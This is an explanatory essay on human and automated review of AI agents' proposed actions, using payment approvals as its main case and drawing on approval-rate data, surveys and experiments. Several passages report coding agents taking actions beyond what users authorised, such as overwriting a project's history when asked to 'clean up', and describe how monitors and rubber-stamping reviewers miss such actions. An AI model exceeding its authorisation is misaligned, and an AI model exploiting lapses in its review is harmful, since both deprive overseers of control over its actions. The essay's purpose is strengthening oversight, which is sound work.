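Asking for a reason only when the controller refuses or changes a payment saves time, but the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests it could lead controllers to approve more wrong payments. When participants had to supply the correct figure each time they marked the AI's figure as wrong, they accepted more wrong figures. Supplying a correction differs slightly from giving a reason, but both make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

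The company can avoid this by making approval and refusal take equal effort, for example by requiring the controller to pick a reason code for either one.

Another approach is to make the reviewer think before seeing the agent's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such *cognitive forcing* designs, including one that asked people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

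For large payments, the app could require the controller to type in the account number from the supplier file before it shows her the agent's number, and then compare the two. She might find this tedious, but in the email fraud it would expose the thief's account immediately, unless someone had changed the file.

### A second reviewer

If the controller misses 30% of bad payments and the treasurer independently misses 30%, both will miss only 9%. The rule for combining their decisions makes a large difference. The table uses the earlier 10,000 payments, of which 100 are bad, and assumes that each reviewer also refuses 5% of the sound ones:

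| Rule | Bad payments approved | Sound payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30 | 495 |
| Both of two must approve | 9 | 965 |
| Any two of three must approve | 22 | 72 |

Requiring any two of three signatures is convenient and prevents most false refusals. But it stops far fewer bad payments than requiring two particular people to agree, because a bad payment gets through even if one of the three refuses it. If each reviewer misses more than half of the bad payments, the rule catches fewer of them than a single reviewer would. Epping and colleagues found this effect when students classified blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, a majority vote missed more of the cancerous cells than individual students did.

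The calculation also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic because the controller and treasurer see the same screen and the same misleading email, and each may count on the other to check. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs with individuals on a flight task. The pairs were as likely as the individuals to follow the automation's wrong directions and to overlook problems it hadn't mentioned.

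A second signature therefore helps most when the second person does a different check from the first. For example, the treasurer could phone the supplier on a number from an old contract while the controller compares the invoice with the order. This seems promising, but these experiments didn't test it with agent approvals.

### Planted test cases

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measuring reviewers by mixing known bad outputs or replays of near misses with the real proposals.

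Planted cases may also change how people judge the real ones. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. One image in three was a test with a known answer, and users learned immediately whether they had got it right. The researchers set the share of test images showing cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%, and kept the share among the remaining images at 20%.

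When 20% of the test cells were cancerous, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. The tests apparently made users more willing to call any cell cancerous, so a company that tries this should also expect reviewers to refuse more sound payments.

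Adding test cases could create considerable extra work. Suppose the controller gets 100 requests a week and one of them is bad. The company would have to add about 24 bad test requests a week to make a fifth of her requests bad, or 98 to make half of them bad. Adding 98 would nearly double her workload and undo any benefit from sending her fewer requests. A few tests a month would give a rough measure of her attention over a year, but probably wouldn't change how often she expects a bad request.

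Signed approvals also complicate these tests, because if the controller approves a planted invoice, her device makes a genuine signature on a payment that must never happen. The payment service has to recognise and reject that payment, but the controller mustn't be able to tell the planted invoice from a real one beforehand. The company could give an outside auditor a sealed list of the test cases before sending them, so that it can't later relabel a real mistake as a test.

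## What records from working systems show

The software in a working system records every approval request and reply, and some companies that build AI agents now publish the totals. Unlike in an experiment, nobody has a list of which proposals were bad. Most of the figures are for coding agents, which request a programmer's permission before steps such as running a command. The programmer clicks a button instead of signing with a private key, but otherwise faces much the same choice as the controller.

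### How often people approve coding agents' requests

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two approval rates for permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure was 97% by August. Both posts promote a feature that has an AI model, rather than the user, review the agent's actions, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human approval.

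Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting a task but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. The difference suggests this but doesn't prove it, because users may reject a sensible plan in favor of a different approach, and most requests for individual actions are for routine commands that nobody would refuse.

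The 97% also leaves out actions that users have allowed to run without a permission request. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run this way. Many of these rules allow any code in a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarizes an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

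*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and approved 713. Because an AI agent made these decisions, the 99% approval rate does not measure how often people approve such actions.

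In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 115 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed separately had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

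Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and other connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't significantly less likely to approve actions this way, with 61% often doing so for at least one type. A company therefore can't assume that a controller who checks the agent's monthly report line by line is equally careful when approving each payment.

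The developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Neither survey had a representative sample, and people may not describe their own carelessness accurately.

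*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't include enough information, for example because it showed a short command that ran a long script. These numbers don't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many approvals went well.

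### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate can reflect a good agent, a careless reviewer or both, and two invented companies show how little it reveals. At each one, an agent makes 1,000 requests and the reviewer refuses 30:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 10 | 100 |
| Bad requests refused | 10 | 14 |
| Good requests refused | 20 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
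| Bad requests approved | 0 | 86 |

An auditor who sees only the approval rate can't tell Company A from Company B. Company A has a good agent and a reviewer who catches every bad request. Company B's agent is ten times worse, and its reviewer stops only 14% of the bad requests.

For a coding study, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

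Participants in Yan's experiment did much better, stopping about 60% of the overreaching actions. But more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The testers were also working on someone else's project, and might have paid more attention to their own files. I expect a controller with her company's money at stake to do better than 13.6%, but no published field data shows by how much.

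In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. A signed approval of the exact action would show that the user had agreed to it, so it could be useful even at a company where software does most of the reviewing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

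A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

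Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because a reviewer who had learned to trust the agents should still inspect the code just as closely. This argument isn't entirely convincing, since it's reasonable to spend less time checking something that has usually been right. The agents also received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved.

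### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Here the person proposes the action and the software checks it, which is the reverse of the controller's role. But a very high override rate, like a very high approval rate, may mean that people have stopped reading what is on the screen.

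*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. In a later study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions.

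In many of the studies, experts, usually pharmacists or doctors, also judged whether the overrides were appropriate by comparing the prescriber's stated reason with the patient's records and clinical guidelines. They considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Where two experts rated the same cases, they generally agreed, so differences of opinion probably don't fully explain the wide range.

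One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, shows particularly well why an override rate doesn't measure quality. It covered several kinds of alert for outpatients, including these three:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, perhaps because the patient had already taken the drug safely, but nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A manager who looked only at override rates would see little difference between these two alerts, and might even think the drug interaction alerts were working best.

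Better-targeted alerts may get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process them. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), but the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. Ranking the departments by diligence on this basis would be a mistake. A company could make the same mistake by comparing its controller's refusal rate with its treasurer's, since the two may get very different requests.

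### Indicators of careless signing

An auditor can calculate several indicators of careless signing from approval records, but many companies will first have to start keeping them. Only 20% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Suppose the controller makes 400 decisions in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, assuming she takes no breaks and does nothing else. If it takes two minutes to open an invoice and compare it with the order and the supplier file, 400 proper reviews would take more than 13 hours. The auditor can conclude that she didn't review them all properly without knowing anything about her attitude or the quality of the agent.

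Counting signed decisions exposes unchecked approvals only when the number is too high for one person to have reviewed them all. A controller who makes 40 decisions a day has time to check them but may not. The count is also misleading if one signature covers a batch of eighty invoices, or if the software has already compared the documents and asks her to examine only one unusual detail. She could try to hide a heavy workload by letting an assistant sign with her phone and PIN, but an auditor who counts decisions by key would still see it. A manager could hide it more effectively by enrolling several keys for people who don't really review anything.

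The average time from display to signature can hide very fast approvals. If the controller spends ten seconds on each of 390 requests and about 41 minutes on each of the other ten, her average is still 72 seconds. The auditor should look at the whole distribution, especially the fastest decisions on large or unusual payments.

The auditor also needs to know when the controller opened the request. The signed context in Schrock's July draft only shows when the software issued it. If she opens a request after 14 minutes and signs ten seconds later, the record will look like a long review. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that the median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. The increase probably came from code waiting in a longer queue, not from reviewers reading for ten extra hours.

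Even if the company also records when each request was displayed, a fast signature may follow a careful review. The controller might examine fifty invoices on paper and then sign them all within two minutes. A reviewer can also easily fake a slow review by leaving the request open during lunch. If managers punish fast approvals, reviewers will learn to wait. Disabling the "Approve" button for 60 seconds will lengthen the recorded times whether or not anyone reads the screen.

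A reviewer who has refused nothing in a year is worth investigating, but her refusal rate depends on which requests reach her. Suppose she refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, and the company then lets 800 harmless ones through automatically. She still refuses the same 30, but her refusal rate rises from 3% to 15%. She can also raise it by refusing requests over trivial details and approving them when the agent resubmits.

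Yu and colleagues suggest having someone check long runs of approvals. If 3% of requests deserve refusal and these arrive at random, the chance that a careful reviewer approves 50 in a row is 0.97^50, or about 22%. A run of 50 is therefore almost no evidence of carelessness. The chance of approving 200 in a row is about 0.2%, so a run that long is worth investigating. But if the agent improves until only 0.5% of its requests deserve refusal, the chance of approving 200 in a row rises to 37%.

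**Errors found on re-review.** Of the four measures, only this one assesses whether the decisions were right. It also takes the most work, so auditors usually apply it to a sample. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a useful design. The researchers sampled 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, including 200 from the group of prescribers who overrode most often. Two people reviewed the cases, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers knew that the sample might include frequent overriders, but they didn't know any individual doctor's override rate, so it couldn't bias them.

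Re-review is unreliable if the second reviewer knows the outcome. Once the real supplier has complained about invoice 7731, the false account number will seem obvious. A second reviewer may also rely on the same forged email as the first and wrongly confirm the decision. A company can make its results look better by choosing lenient reviewers or by counting only missing signatures, not bad payments, as errors.

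I'd give re-review the most weight and use the other three to decide where to look. A ten-second approval of a first payment to a new account is a good reason to re-examine that payment, but it isn't evidence of fraud. An auditor should also be cautious if a company starts basing bonuses on any of these figures, because reviewers will then have a reason to improve the figure instead of their decisions.

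### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per decision

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed off on claim denials in bulk without opening patients' files. Cigna's software marked a claim for denial when the test or procedure wasn't on the insurer's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to company records, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

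Cigna disputed the report, describing the system as a simple way to sort claims and pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive services. The company said nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment.

Customers filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case but let others go ahead. The judge considered whether the allegations, if true, would support a valid legal claim, and did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

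A stronger signature would not have prevented these denials, because the doctors' approvals were genuine and a doctor can approve a batch with a passkey as easily as with a click. Requiring a separate fingerprint scan for every claim would have slowed the doctors down, but a company that wanted fast denials would have been unlikely to choose that design.

Signed records might have exposed the practice earlier, but only if someone outside Cigna could see all of them. A patient with a single denial letter could not tell that the same doctor had rejected thousands of other claims that day. A regulator with a month of signing times could have spotted the pattern quickly. Cigna's own spreadsheets already contained the damaging figures, so exposing the practice required access to the records, not better cryptography.

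### Foreclosure affidavits: genuine and false signatures

After the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage companies had to process an enormous number of foreclosures. In many states, they needed a court's permission to take a home and supported their case with an *affidavit*, a sworn statement by an employee who claimed to know the facts of the loan. In 2010, the public learned that employees had signed huge numbers of these affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as *robo-signing*.

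Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That is about one a minute over 21 eight-hour working days. He admitted that he didn't verify the details or sign in front of the notary who certified his signature. A lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine obtained some of this testimony by questioning him. The affidavit in the homeowner's case looked normal by itself.

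Staff at DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, signed other employees' names, so documents supposedly signed by the same person had visibly different handwriting. According to the US Justice Department, the company produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents.

In February 2012, the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company. The settlement required the servicers to base affidavits on a real review of the loan records, under court orders that have since expired. DocX's former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013.

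Digital signatures would not have changed Stephan's decisions, because they would have confirmed only that he signed each affidavit, which he never denied. As with Cigna, a complete record of signing times could have shown how many he was signing before a lawyer happened to ask.

Stronger signatures could have prevented much of the fraud at DocX. If each employee had signed with a passkey on her own device, a colleague would have needed that device and her PIN or fingerprint to sign in her name. This assumes the company didn't control enrolment. DocX's managers organised the false signing, and they could also have registered several people's keys under one name.

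### Bybit: valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion worth of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Its wallet required several people to sign each transaction. The signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet, believing it was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

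The FBI publicly attributed the theft to North Korea five days later, which is an investigative conclusion and not a court verdict. Bybit kept operating and said it had replaced the missing funds. In April 2025, Zhou said investigators could still trace about two thirds of the stolen money but had lost track of more than a quarter. Less than 4% had been frozen.

Stronger signatures would not have helped at Bybit, because the signatures were already cryptographically valid. The signers saw false information about the transaction, and neither longer keys nor more signers looking at the same information would have stopped it. Each signer needed an independent way to see what the transaction would do. EP faces the same display problem.

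After the theft, anyone could use the public record to confirm which keys had signed and follow the money between addresses, so Bybit couldn't plausibly have hidden the loss. But the record doesn't include what the signers saw, so investigators needed evidence from the computers involved to learn that the signers had been deceived.

### Records that identified a killer and cleared the innocent

Good records have also helped establish who did something. In 2003, detectives investigated suspicious deaths at Somerset Medical Center in New Jersey. The hospital kept drugs in computerised cabinets that recorded every request under a nurse's login, including cancelled ones. The records showed that one nurse, Charles Cullen, had requested a heart drug his patients didn't need, and had often then cancelled the request. He had opened the drawer and taken the drug anyway. Cullen later pleaded guilty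 to 29 murders.

The cancelled requests mattered because a log of only completed withdrawals would have missed them. An approval system should likewise keep refused, changed and expired requests. The records also had to be available when investigators needed them. According to Charles Graeber's book *The Good Nurse* (2013), the hospital told detectives that the cabinets stored only 30 days of data, but the detectives learned from the manufacturer that older records still existed. A digital signature would probably have added little, because a colleague's explanation of the pattern and Cullen's confession connected him to the login.

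The British Post Office scandal is the closest example of records clearing people, though those people had first been convicted on the basis of worse records. Between 1999 and 2015, hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office insisted that nobody else could change a branch's accounts.

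In 2019 the High Court in London found that Horizon had serious bugs and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch data without the local operator's knowledge. Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors were important evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

If each branch had signed its own transactions with a key that Fujitsu didn't have, an entry that Fujitsu added would have lacked a valid signature. Signatures would have helped less with the bugs. If the software had calculated the wrong total and asked the operator to sign it at the end of the day, her signature would have been valid even though the total was wrong.
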